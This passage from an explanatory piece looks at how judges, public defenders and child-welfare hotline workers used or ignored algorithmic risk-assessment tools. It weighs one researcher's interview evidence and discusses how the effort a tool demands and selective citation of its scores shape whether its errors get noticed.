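Pruss approached 86 judges, and 15 (17 per cent) agreed to take part, some of them through referrals. Some judges declined because they did not know the tool, and Pruss thinks those who took part probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. That would make their not using the tool more striking. However, she discloses that she has joined campaigns against such technology and that this influenced her questions, which is a reason for caution about her account. The finding that judges ignored the tool is secure because the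 Commission's figures agree with it, but the ranking of their reasons depends on one researcher's reading of 15 conversations.

### Who could see the errors, and who could ignore them

| | Hotline workers | Public defenders | Pennsylvania judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did users see the tool err? | They saw wrong scores, but apparently did not detect the fault | Seldom had the chance, because they hardly used it | Most did not look at its output |
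| Did they have better information? | Yes, the caller's account and the correct records | Probably in their own cases, but not in the quiz | They could question the defendant, and many thought this was enough |
| How could they ignore it? | By making another decision, with approval if the label was "mandatory" | By not logging in | By not reading a box on a form |

Only the hotline workers regularly saw wrong outputs while making decisions. They were also best able to correct them, because they could find the facts the tool had lost by searching. The defenders and judges stopped earlier, before any particular error could matter to them.

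The effort each tool required may explain much of this difference. At the hotline, the score appeared automatically, and workers had to persuade a supervisor to reject the "mandatory" label. Defenders saw a prediction only if they made the effort to look it up. If the county had put its scores behind a login, the workers might have used them as rarely as the defenders did, even with the same fault and accuracy. An agency that counts only how often staff use a tool could easily conclude that they have lost trust in it when its website is just inconvenient.

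Users who are free to ignore a tool can also use it selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. Unlike the Pennsylvania judges, these judges cited pretrial scores in some hearings to justify punitive conditions, which helped them deal with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites a score only when it supports a decision she has already made can use the tool for years without learning how often it is wrong.
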